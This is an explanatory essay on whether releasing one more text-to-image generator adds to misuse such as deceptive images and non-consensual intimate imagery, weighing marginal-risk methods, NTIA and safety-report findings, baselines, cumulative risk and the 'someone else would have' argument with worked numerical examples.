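# Does releasing another text-to-image generator add to misuse when comparable ones already exist?

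## Text-to-image generators, how they are released, and the claim that one more changes nothing

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description. A user types "a lighthouse in a snowstorm, oil painting" and gets a picture of it seconds later. These models reached the general public in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

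Some people use text-to-image generators to fake news photographs or to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. When a company releases a new model and critics raise these abuses, a common reply is that comparable tools already exist, so one more adds little or nothing. The reply is plausible and may be right in some cases, but it combines several claims, and one can be true while another is false. Which claims hold depends a good deal on how the tools work and who has been able to get them.

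### How a generator makes a picture

Developers start with a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. In the most common design, the diffusion model, they add random noise to each picture and train a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise across many pictures and many noise levels, from a light speckle to pure static.

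To generate a picture, the model works in reverse, starting with static and removing a little noise at each step, guided by the user's text, until a coherent picture emerges. A University of Virginia (2026) guide to current models describes two other designs. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, takes a straighter path from noise to picture and so needs fewer steps. Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that Nvidia released an autoregressive model in November 2026, though most downloadable generators in wide use still rely on diffusion.

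The images a model can produce depend on the pictures it was trained on. A text prompt alone can produce a likeness of a head of state, who appears in thousands of captioned training photographs, but not of a corner-shop owner who appears in none. Some developers remove sexual material from the training data because a model trained without it is worse at producing it.

In image editing, the user uploads a photograph and describes an alteration, and the model works from both. The photograph supplies the face that the training data lacked. Developers compete on how well their models preserve a person's likeness. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* advertises a face that stays recognisable through changes of pose, expression and viewpoint, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* advertises subjects that look more recognisable in new settings. This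 is useful to anyone who wants a family portrait in the style of a comic book, but it also lets a user make recognisable images of a stranger from a holiday photo.

### Hosted release and open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts model releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The most important distinction for misuse is whether a model stays on the developer's computers.

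A hosted model stays with its developer, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse some requests, check finished pictures, keep logs, limit how many images an account makes and close accounts. If a filter proves too weak, the developer can later strengthen it for every user at once.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. Solaiman notes that downloads make misuse hard to track and make safety controls, such as content filters, easier to disable. The developer also can't take the model back, because people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and pass them on even if the developer deletes its download page. Developers can lose control even before the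 planned release. Stability AI, the company behind the generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

People who download a model can also alter it and share the altered versions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of images so that it reliably generates a chosen person, style or kind of content. One method that needs relatively little computing power, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small add-on file that its maker can share. Both altered models and add-ons are model variants. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how variants spread. Developers publish a model, hosting sites distribute it, and other people alter it and upload their variants, which others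 alter again. Some variants end up in simple apps that require no technical skill.

Hardware limits this somewhat, since the largest models will not run on a home computer, but the barrier has never been very high for image generators. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory in 2022, which meant an expensive gaming card. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a far better model that runs on cards with 8 gigabytes.

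### What was available when

People were faking photographs long before text-to-image generators existed. A skilled person with enough time could use a photo editor such as Photoshop to put one person's head on another's body. From 2017 onwards, face-swapping programs and AI tools that produced fake nudes spread more widely, some of them as free software. Kamachee and colleagues describe the tools before 2022 as limited because they required skill, were slow or inflexible, or produced images of uneven realism.

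OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted model in April 2022, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. The table shows the main model lines since then. Its scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models using people's choices between pairs of pictures and whose newest entries date from September 2026. The scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess. Under the standard formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The leaderboard fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000.

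| When | What appeared | How people could get it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Photo editors | Ordinary software, with skill and time | – |
| 2017 onwards | Face-swapping and related AI tools | Partly free software, uneven results | – |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Hosted | 542 |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Open weights | 455 (version 1.5, October 2022) |
| July 2023 | Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | Open weights | 677 |
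| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [dev] | Open weights | 841 |
| November 2025 | FLUX.2 [dev] | Open weights | 1000 |
| September 2026 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Open weights | 1035 |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Hosted | 1195 |
| October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | Open weights | Not in the ranking |
| November 2026 | GPT Image 2.6 | Hosted | Not in the ranking |

Hosted models lead. The 160-point gap between OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model in the ranking, implies that people would prefer the hosted model's picture in roughly 72% of pairings. The ranking was similar in November 2026 on Arena, a site where visitors vote between the outputs of two anonymous models. Proprietary models held the first twenty places, and the highest-ranked model under any other kind of licence, also from Alibaba, was 21st. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology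 outlet IT之家, reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered at 11th at the end of that month, the best position for a Chinese model.

Even so, open-weight models are only about a year behind hosted ones. ByteDance's hosted Seedream 4.0 scores 1028, the highest in the Artificial Analysis ranking among models released by September 2025. Qwen-Image-2.1 reached that level a year later. FLUX 3 Image Klein may be slightly better, since Black Forest Labs ranks it above Qwen-Image-2.1 in its own internal tests.

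Votes like these measure which picture people like better, not which one would fool a newspaper reader or whether the model's safeguards would have let a harmful request through. Similar leaderboard scores are therefore fairly weak evidence that two generators are equally open to misuse.

### Deceptive images and inappropriate images

Misuse of these generators falls into two categories, deceptive images and inappropriate images. Deceptive images do harm by making people believe something false, such as a photograph of an explosion that never happened, a candidate in a compromising scene, or a forged picture used in a fraud. Inappropriate images do harm whether or not anyone believes them. They include non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images made or altered with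 AI. They also include sexual or violent images that reach people who did not want them.

In *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) reviewed the literature available a year after DALL-E 2 and marked whether researchers had only predicted each of 22 risks or had investigated it empirically. They found several predictions of fraud and scams but no observations, and an observation of sexualised images of children that none of the papers they reviewed had predicted. One review of a young literature is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to judge a new model only by the harms its critics predicted.

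Better pictures also affect the two families differently. A deceptive image has to survive scrutiny, so realism matters, at least until viewers stop noticing flaws. An intimate image of a real person hurts its victim even if everyone knows it is fake, as long as the person is recognisable. For this kind of harm, greater realism may matter less than making it easier to put a particular face into a picture.

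### The claim, and three things it can mean

A defender of the claim can make a good case that withholding a new generator would prevent little abuse. Someone who wants an abusive picture can already use widely available photo editors, or one of several open-weight generators that make photographic pictures on a home computer and have filters a user can strip out. The older generators would give much the same result, and their pictures are already good enough to humiliate or deceive, so better quality would help the abuser little. Withholding the new model would also deprive designers, researchers and small firms of a better tool. The argument gets stronger every year, because nobody can recall the weights already in circulation and the existing supply never shrinks.

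Much of that is true. What it establishes depends on which of three things the defender means.

- **No worse images.** The new model cannot make a more harmful picture than existing tools can. This is a claim about quality, and testers can check it by giving old and new models the same tasks.
- **No more people.** Nobody who was previously unable to make such pictures can make them now. This is a claim about access, and it turns on price, skill, equipment, safeguards and the chance of getting caught.
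- **No more harm.** The number and severity of abuses end up no higher than they would have been without the release. This is a claim about the world, and only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened can settle it.

Showing that a new generator makes no better pictures than existing ones doesn't show that it adds no harm, and most of the trouble comes from treating the first claim as proof of the second. A model can match its predecessors in quality and still let far more people make such pictures. That wider access need not increase harm, if the new users don't want to abuse anyone or if those who do were already managing with another tool. Harm can also rise when image quality and the number of users stay the same. If each picture takes four seconds instead of an afternoon, someone who used to target one classmate can target thirty.

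Critics of this claim can also conclude too much. A critic who shows that a new model makes more convincing fakes has refuted only the claim about quality. If the old fakes were already convincing enough for their purpose, the improvement may not add any victims.

### Comparable pictures, unequal access: 2022

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion were similar in quality but very different in access. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever*, published within days of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, called the two comparable in quality. Later votes roughly support this, and if anything favour DALL-E 2, the older model. Its score of 542 against 455 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 implies that people would pick its picture about 62% of the time, while Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, is level with it at 548.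 Someone who asked only whether Stable Diffusion could make better pictures than DALL-E 2 would have concluded that its release added nothing.

Kamachee and colleagues list the safeguards OpenAI used to prevent harmful pictures in DALL-E 2. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the finished pictures, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

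Stable Diffusion came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and nobody could enforce the terms. Its training data, a loosely curated scrape of the web, held a substantial amount of sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that variants of the model became effective tools for NCII, though they do not think the release alone caused this. Stable Diffusion was not especially easy to use at first, and early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. Misuse widened over the following months because other people developed friendlier interfaces, more fine-tuned variants, and a personalisation method, published in September 2022, that needed only three to five photographs of a person. Outsiders could not have built on DALL-E 2 in the same way, because only OpenAI had the weights.

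A developer publishing open weights in 2026 can fairly object that Stable Diffusion was a special case, because it was the first model to combine that quality with that openness, whereas a new model would join many others. The question is then what the new model makes easier than existing open models do. That may be very little, but it can't be assumed to be nothing, because models that produce similar pictures can still differ in the hardware they need, the safeguards their developers built in, and the work it takes to depict a particular person. In 2022, depicting a particular person usually required further training. Some open-weight models can now do it from reference photographs without that training.

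## How to measure the harm a new release adds

The harm a release adds is usually called marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines it as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report notes that some AI companies now state the risk they will tolerate in these terms. Applying the definition is difficult because it means comparing a world in which a developer releases a model with one in which it doesn't, and nobody can observe both.

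The method that later reports lean on comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their subject is large general-purpose models with widely available weights, which includes image generators such as Stable Diffusion XL as well as language models. They adapted the method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system, how they would do it, and what already stands in their way. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

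1. Describe the threat: what the misuse is, how people would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical (such as filters on social media) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once those defences have done their work.
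5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, since defences also improve.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will get better or cheaper.

Public arguments about image generators tend to skip most of the steps needed to measure added harm. A critic shows that a new model can make an abusive picture, which describes a threat, and a defender replies that people could already make such pictures, which describes an existing risk. Both may be right, but neither has addressed how much harm the new model adds.

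### Altered intimate images, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, including digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They write that the people responsible for NCII are typically individuals or coordinated online groups, who make pictures of both people they know and public figures.

The risk was already substantial, because people had photo editors and face-swapping tools. According to a 2020 investigation, users of a single bot on a messaging app had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older AI techniques. Some abusers used such images for extortion.

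Existing defences were fairly weak. The software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely, so open-source developers' attempts to discourage misuse were unlikely to be enough. The better defences were on the platforms where people share the pictures. One non-profit, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms.

For evidence of marginal risk, they compared open models with older tools and with hosted models. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone has shared the result, a non-expert will find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Developers of hosted models can enforce restrictions that users of an open model can easily get around. They also cited several real incidents in which people had used open models to depict particular people and clearly harmed the victims. They concluded that open models posed considerable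 marginal risk.

The added harm looked hard to defend against. Many generators run on a phone or a laptop, so keeping the general models out of circulation was no longer feasible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible and warranted to crack down on variants built specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and on the distribution of the pictures. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an earlier post about a policy brief on the same subject, makes a similar case for acting at such choke points rather than on the models. New laws might help, though abusers can share pictures through anonymous or encrypted channels.

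Kapoor and colleagues finished with their assumptions, one of which matters a good deal for later releases. They assumed that people would go on misusing the models already in circulation even if future models had robust safeguards. That is also the best premise available to a developer who argues that one more model changes little. The finding of considerable marginal risk compares open-weight image models as a class with photo editors and hosted models. It doesn't show whether the twentieth such model adds to the risk from the nineteen before it, so a critic who cites it against a particular release in 2026 also needs evidence about that release.

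The other case was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk here, even though the models were as open and as impossible to recall as in the first case. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. Defenders could also run the same tools on their own systems and fix the flaws they found, whereas a person shown in a fake intimate picture has no comparable fix.

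Findings about how much harm a model adds go out of date. A February 2024 finding that AI added little to existing hacking tools is weak evidence about models developed two years later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that by 2026 Anthropic had kept a model called Mythos from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

### What earlier studies left out

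Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse. Six were incomplete.

Lakatos (2023) showed that sites offering non-consensual intimate images (NCII) drew tens of millions of visitors and that open models were driving the growth in services that make them. The study did not compare open models with hosted ones or with Photoshop, or examine existing defences. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not show that the cost of writing had been limiting propagandists. Kapoor and colleagues think the cost of distribution probably matters more. It is similarly unclear whether the cost of making faked news photographs limits their use.

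The one complete study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff in 2023, dealt with CSAM. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated material to the Stable Diffusion family of models, and reviewed the legal and technical defences and the weaknesses of each.

A study could be correct and still get a low grade, which meant only that it had not shown, on its own, whether open models add risk. So a developer who quotes the six-out-of-seven figure as reassurance has misread it.

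Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. It can't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or count what people lose if a developer withholds a model, so it can't by itself settle whether to release anything. It covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. That is a real gap for image generators, as the unpredicted harm in Bird and colleagues' review shows. The method can also show that developers, hosting sites and social media platforms need to act together, but it can't make them do so.

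### Compared with what?

The analyst also has to choose a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow it to be either the current situation or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through a website. Zhang points out that marginal-risk comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. Without a shared baseline, two people can examine the same model and correctly report opposite findings.

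Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a new generator in late 2026. Its pictures are no better than those of the best existing open-weight models, but it runs on a cheaper graphics card and can reproduce a face from reference photographs without fine-tuning.

Compared with photo editors, the new model adds a great deal of harm. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says that making fake intimate pictures as realistic as the model's used to take considerable skill and a lot of time. But any competent generator released since 2022 looks harmful against this baseline, because the comparison also counts everything that earlier generators had already made possible.

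How much an open model adds to the misuse already possible with hosted models depends on the type of harm and on how good the hosted models' filters are. The developer of a hosted model can block requests for sexual pictures of real people, so an open model adds to NCII, though less than it would if filters never failed. NTIA notes that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, but it also says that open models produce most such material. An open model may add little to political fakes, since people can already make them with hosted models.

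The new model makes no better pictures than the open-weight models already in circulation. It does run on cheaper hardware and needs no fine-tuning, so any harm it adds would come from people whom the older models' requirements had put off.

The remaining baseline is a more restricted release of the same model, such as a hosted service with filters or a release to vetted users first. This comparison isolates the effect of publishing the weights. Publishing them adds the abuse that the filters would have stopped and that people would not have carried out with another tool. That is very little if the abusers would have gone straight to an older open model.

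A developer with a finished model needs a baseline that includes the existing open-weight generators, because those will still be available if the developer keeps the model hosted, delays it or drops it. A baseline of only photo editors and hosted models is reasonable for a historian, or for a legislator considering open-weight generators as a class, but it is a poor one for the developer's decision.

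### Two official answers

NTIA (2024) published its report on 30 July 2024, after a presidential order told it to review large models with widely available weights. It did not pick a single baseline. In the chapter that sets out its approach, NTIA's *Background*, it counts a risk as marginal only if all of the following hold:

- Models with public weights pose more of the risk than comparable models whose weights are private.
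- These models pose more of it than other technology does, including search engines and smaller AI models.
- Future open-weight models would pose it over and above the ones already released.

To count as adding harm, a release has to look worse than hosted models, older tools and existing open-weight models all at once. That test is demanding, and it gets harder to meet every year as more models are released. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

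NTIA applied the test to images and found that open models increase the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material over both closed models and existing technologies, because they let people produce more of it, faster. For political deepfakes, it thought current open models might not add substantially to the harm, given what closed models could already do.

NTIA's finding on intimate and child abuse images covers closed models and older technology, but not what a new open-weight generator would add to those already released. On this question, NTIA only forecasts that the threat will probably grow as open models advance. The report was about models with at least 10 billion parameters, but no open-weight text-to-image model was larger than that at the time, so NTIA extrapolated from smaller ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million. Read literally,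 NTIA's test puts Stable Diffusion among the smaller AI models that a new release has to exceed. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and not restrict those then available.

Two years later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) gave the second answer in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights. Their advice is meant for the most capable general-purpose models, so it applies to image generators only by analogy.

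The case for comparing a new model with existing ones is that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Developers shouldn't rely too heavily on this comparison, though. Most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against any baseline. A comparison made on release day also can't establish how much harm will follow, because other people will alter the model. Developers should therefore test the most harmful version someone could make from the weights, and test again after any material change. Small increases in risk can also accumulate over many releases, even when each one looks acceptable.

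One rule from Tse and colleagues scales precautions to a model's capability relative to the best closed models, so a release well below that level needs only a light check. This rule would work badly for intimate images. Stable Diffusion's pictures were no better than those of the hosted DALL-E 2, but a light check on capability would have missed the features that mattered, which were its removable filter and the ease of fine-tuning it.

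They are more helpful on the alternatives to full release. They say developers often have to decide which channel to use rather than whether to release at all. In August 2026, Z.AI gave its own GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to API users, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A restricted release is therefore a baseline that a developer can choose in practice.

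### Adding it up

None of these documents contains a formula for the added harm, but it isn't hard to write one. Divide the people who might misuse a generator into groups, and for each group compare what happens with the release and without it:

Added harm = sum over all groups of N × (p₁ × m₁ × h₁ − p₀ × m₀ × h₀)

N is the number of people in the group, p is the share of them who make abusive images, m is how many images each of those people makes, and h is the average harm per image. The subscript 1 means with the release, and 0 means without it. In both cases, p and m have to include images made with any tool, old or new. Otherwise somebody who switches from an old generator to the new one would count as a new abuser.

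The groups matter because people respond differently to the same obstacle. Zhang criticizes risk assessments for often leaving their assumptions about misusers unstated, and proposes describing misusers by attributes such as technical skill, money and time. He writes about weapons and cyberattacks, but the advice applies equally to image abuse. Bengio and colleagues observe that removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy.

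In this example, which uses invented numbers, a new open-weight generator has a one-click interface and there are two groups of users. The 1,000 determined users make 100 abusive images each, whichever tools are available. The other 1,000,000 are casual users. Existing tools are hard enough to use that only 0.1% of casual users misuse one, but 1% would misuse a one-click tool. Each casual user who misuses a tool makes 5 abusive images. Every abusive image is equally harmful, so h is 1 throughout.

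| Group | People | Share who misuse a tool, without → with the release | Images each | Images without the release | Images with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 1,000 | 100% → 100% | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Casual | 1,000,000 | 0.1% → 1% | 5 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | | | | 105,000 | 150,000 |

The release adds 45,000 images, all from casual users. An investigator who interviewed only determined users would miss this increase, because the release doesn't change what they do. A tester who compared the tools' images would miss it too, since the new tool needn't make better ones. To add the same harm through image quality alone, with casual misuse still at 0.1%, the release would have to make each of the original 105,000 images about 43% more harmful.

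The measured increase in harm also depends on the unit. The number of images rises by 43%, but the number of people making them rises from 2,000 to 11,000. If casual abusers mostly target people they know, and victims seldom share an abuser, the number of victims could grow by a far larger percentage than the number of images.

The groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result. The 1% in the example may therefore depend on what a few of the determined users do in the months after the release, which is hard to test beforehand.

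Treating every image as equally harmful is also a simplification. NTIA warns that a flood of new CSAM can overwhelm moderators and the police, so each extra image also makes the rest harder to deal with. Each extra deceptive image, by contrast, may add less harm than the one before. Some researchers NTIA cites argue that the bottleneck in disinformation is getting people to see it, and a thousand more fake photographs that nobody looks at add almost no harm.

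The same example shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. The total with the release stays at 150,000 images, and only the imagined alternative to the release changes. These numbers are also invented.

| World without the release | Determined users make | Casual users make | Total | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editors only | 10 images each | None, for lack of skill | 10,000 | 140,000 |
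| Photo editors and hosted models | 50 each, slowed by filters | 5 each, 0.1% of them | 55,000 | 95,000 |
| Existing open-weight models as well | 100 each | 5 each, 0.1% of them | 105,000 | 45,000 |
| All of these, plus a hosted version of the new model with leaky filters | 100 each | 5 each, 0.6% of them | 130,000 | 20,000 |

A critic could truthfully say that the model adds 140,000 abusive images, and its developer that it adds 20,000. If another developer was about to publish something similar anyway, the figure would be lower still. The last row also counts against the developer, because a hosted one-click tool with leaky filters adds 25,000 images of its own compared with not releasing the model at all.

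### Use of a tool is not the same as added harm

Suppose everyone in the first version of the example switches to the new tool, and an accurate count finds that they make 150,000 abusive images with it. Of these, 105,000 are substitution, because the same people would have made them with something else, so the release adds only 45,000.

The additional share can be very different for the same release. If the determined users stay with their old tools and only the casual ones switch, the count for the new tool drops to 50,000, of which 45,000 are still additional. Judged by its count, the tool now looks a third as bad, but it has added the same amount of harm. With open weights there may be no count, since the developer has no logs of what people do on their own computers.

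Now suppose the new generator is no easier to use than the old ones, so casual misuse stays at 0.1%. The total is then 105,000 images with or without the release. The release adds none, even if every abuser switches to the new model and makes all 105,000 images with it.

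## When every developer says its release makes no difference

The formula for added harm covers one release at a time and holds everything else fixed. A developer can apply it honestly and correctly find that a new generator adds almost no harm, and another developer can do the same six months later. If they all reason this way, the small increases can add up, and each developer can excuse its own release by pointing to releases that others haven't made yet.

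### Ten small increases

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises total harm by less than 10% over the level after the previous release. Ten developers release generators in turn, and each raises harm by 5%. All ten pass, but the increases compound, so harm ends up 63% higher than it started (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63). A fixed limit of 25% above the starting level would have allowed the first four releases, which take harm to 22% above the start, and blocked the fifth, which would have taken it to 28%.

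The moving test also allows a larger absolute increase with each release. If people were making 100,000 abusive images a year at the start and each release raised the total by 5%, the first would add 5,000 and the tenth about 7,800. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

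The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario, in which increases in risk can compound even when each looks acceptable. It advises companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before comparing a new model with what already exists. The 2026 edition repeats the warning and adds that it is hard to estimate how any one release will change the risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a model with a world that has only 2023-level technology, or with the riskiest models already available. The second baseline rises with every release, and the paper's review of company policies found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used.

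This does not prove that harm from image generators accumulates. The 5% is invented, and later increases may be smaller because only so many people want to make abusive images. If the first release adds 5% and each later one adds half as much as the one before, ten releases raise harm by only about 10%. But a real 5% increase would be very hard to detect, because counts of abuse can easily change by more than that when the police look harder or victims become more willing to report. A developer who finds no measurable increase has therefore not ruled out a small one that adds up over many releases.

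### Fixed limits

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, strongly object to measuring a new model's risk against a moving baseline. The harms they consider include CSAM and NCII. They argue that because more models come out every year, using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. They worry most about open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and say that judging each open release against the previous one would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They still think it useful to compare a model with standard tools such as internet search.

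Older industries often set fixed limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

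European transport regulators require a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. A railway supplier therefore has to match good existing practice, and every improvement makes the test harder for the next supplier. Marginal risk also compares a new product with existing ones, but it lowers the standard if a developer uses the least protected generator in circulation as the baseline, because the test then gets easier each time someone carelessly releases one with weaker safeguards.

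Fixed limits have a serious weakness, though. Suppose the first five releases have raised total harm to 28% above its starting level, and a sixth developer arrives with a generator that abusers would only use in place of an older one. Tse and colleagues would count its added risk as minimal. A regulator that limits the total increase to 25% would still have to refuse it. Refusing it would prevent no harm and would give up the new tool's benefits. If the sixth generator has good safeguards and would draw some casual abusers away from a laxer one, refusing it would leave harm higher than releasing it.

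A regulator could avoid this problem by setting a shared allowance of 25% and deducting what each release adds to misuse. A release that added nothing could go ahead even after the allowance had run out. But somebody would have to estimate increases of a few per cent, which nobody can yet do reliably. The allowance would also go to whoever released first, even if a later model were far more useful.

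Developers could instead let the baseline move and plan to reduce total misuse before it becomes unacceptable, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends. With open weights, that reduction would have to come from hosting sites, social media platforms and the police.

### "Someone else would have"

So far each release has added at least a little to misuse. A more sweeping excuse is that a release adds nothing in the long run, because a rival would soon have released a very similar generator.

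Parmy Olson, a technology columnist, wrote of Stable Diffusion in the Taipei Times in August 2022 that "if Stability AI had not done it, someone else would have". Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, told her something similar. When she pointed out that "Stability" was an odd name for a company about to cause so much disruption, he replied that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". He also told her that developers in Russia had already replicated the model.

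Suppose they were right that a rival would probably have followed. It still matters how probably and how soon. Take a period of 36 months in which a generator, once public, causes the same amount of harm every month. If the developer withholds it, there is an 80% chance that a rival releases an equivalent six months later, and a 20% chance that nobody does within the period. These numbers are invented. Releasing now adds 6 months of harm in the first case and 36 in the second:

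Expected added harm = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 4.8 + 7.2 = 12 months

In expectation, the developer is responsible for a third of the 36 months of harm that follow the release, even though a rival was very likely to appear soon. More than half of that third comes from the unlikely case in which no rival appears.

In general, the added harm is q × d + (1 − q) × T, where q is the chance that a rival releases if this developer doesn't, d is the delay before the rival's release, and T is the length of the period being considered. The added harm is zero only if a rival is certain to release an equivalent at once. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

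| If the developer withholds the generator | Expected added months of harm | Share of the 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is certain to follow after 6 months | 6 | 17% |
| 80% chance of a rival after 1 month | 8 | 22% |
| 80% chance of a rival after 6 months | 12 | 33% |
| 40% chance of a rival after 6 months | 24 | 67% |
| 80% chance after 6 months, but the rival's generator causes half as much harm | 24 | 67% |

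The last row matters because "someone else" might have released something different. In 2022 other organisations could build generators of this kind, but not all of them intended to release the weights. Olson notes that Google had a model whose pictures looked more realistic than DALL-E 2's, but was withholding it because of the risk of misuse. If a rival would have released a hosted model, or an open one trained on filtered data, that is a poor excuse for releasing an unfiltered one.

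Assuming constant monthly harm also somewhat understates the developer's share. Abuse of Stable Diffusion spread as other people built easier tools around it. If monthly harm instead grows steadily from the day of release, a six-month delay postpones all of that growth. With the same 80% chance of a rival, the developer's expected share of the harm rises from 33% to about 44%.

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, accept that AI generators of offensive content were probably always inevitable, but "not this soon". They value the delay because it gives regulation and safety work a better chance of keeping up, a benefit the sum leaves out. If a legislature passes a law or hosting sites agree on rules during a six-month delay, the delay can reduce harm long after the rival's release, whereas if nobody prepares, the benefit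 ends after six months.

The excuse also works better for some harms than for others. An angry online post, *marginal risk is bs*, imagines a careless biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second, equally careless laboratory opens, the monthly chance that at least one starts a pandemic rises to 1.99%, so the first laboratory's recklessness hardly excuses the second's. Deliberate image abuse is different, because an abuser needs only one generator and may not care which. Sexual or violent pictures that people didn't ask for are more like the laboratory accidents, since they become more common as more people use poorly filtered generators.

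Even for deliberate abuse, a rival's generator replaces this one only if abusers know about it and can easily switch to it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) question both conditions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Their examples concern weapons and cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to image generators. An obscure download and a one-click feature in a famous app may use equally good models but reach very different people. Williams and colleagues add a third condition, which they think is unlikely to hold, that two models together give an abuser nothing that one alone would not.

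### When rivals watch each other

The 80% in the calculation has to be the chance that a rival releases *if this developer doesn't*. That can be much lower than the chance that a rival releases at all, because developers react to one another.

Casper and colleagues describe how one generator can lead to another. OpenAI guarded DALL-E 2 closely, but it had shown that such a generator could be built and had published much of how it worked. Even without the details, they argue, knowing that something can be done makes it easier to raise money for a copy. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was one of the main inspirations for Stable Diffusion. If an OpenAI executive had said in April 2022 that someone else would soon release a similar generator, the executive would have been predicting something OpenAI was helping to cause.

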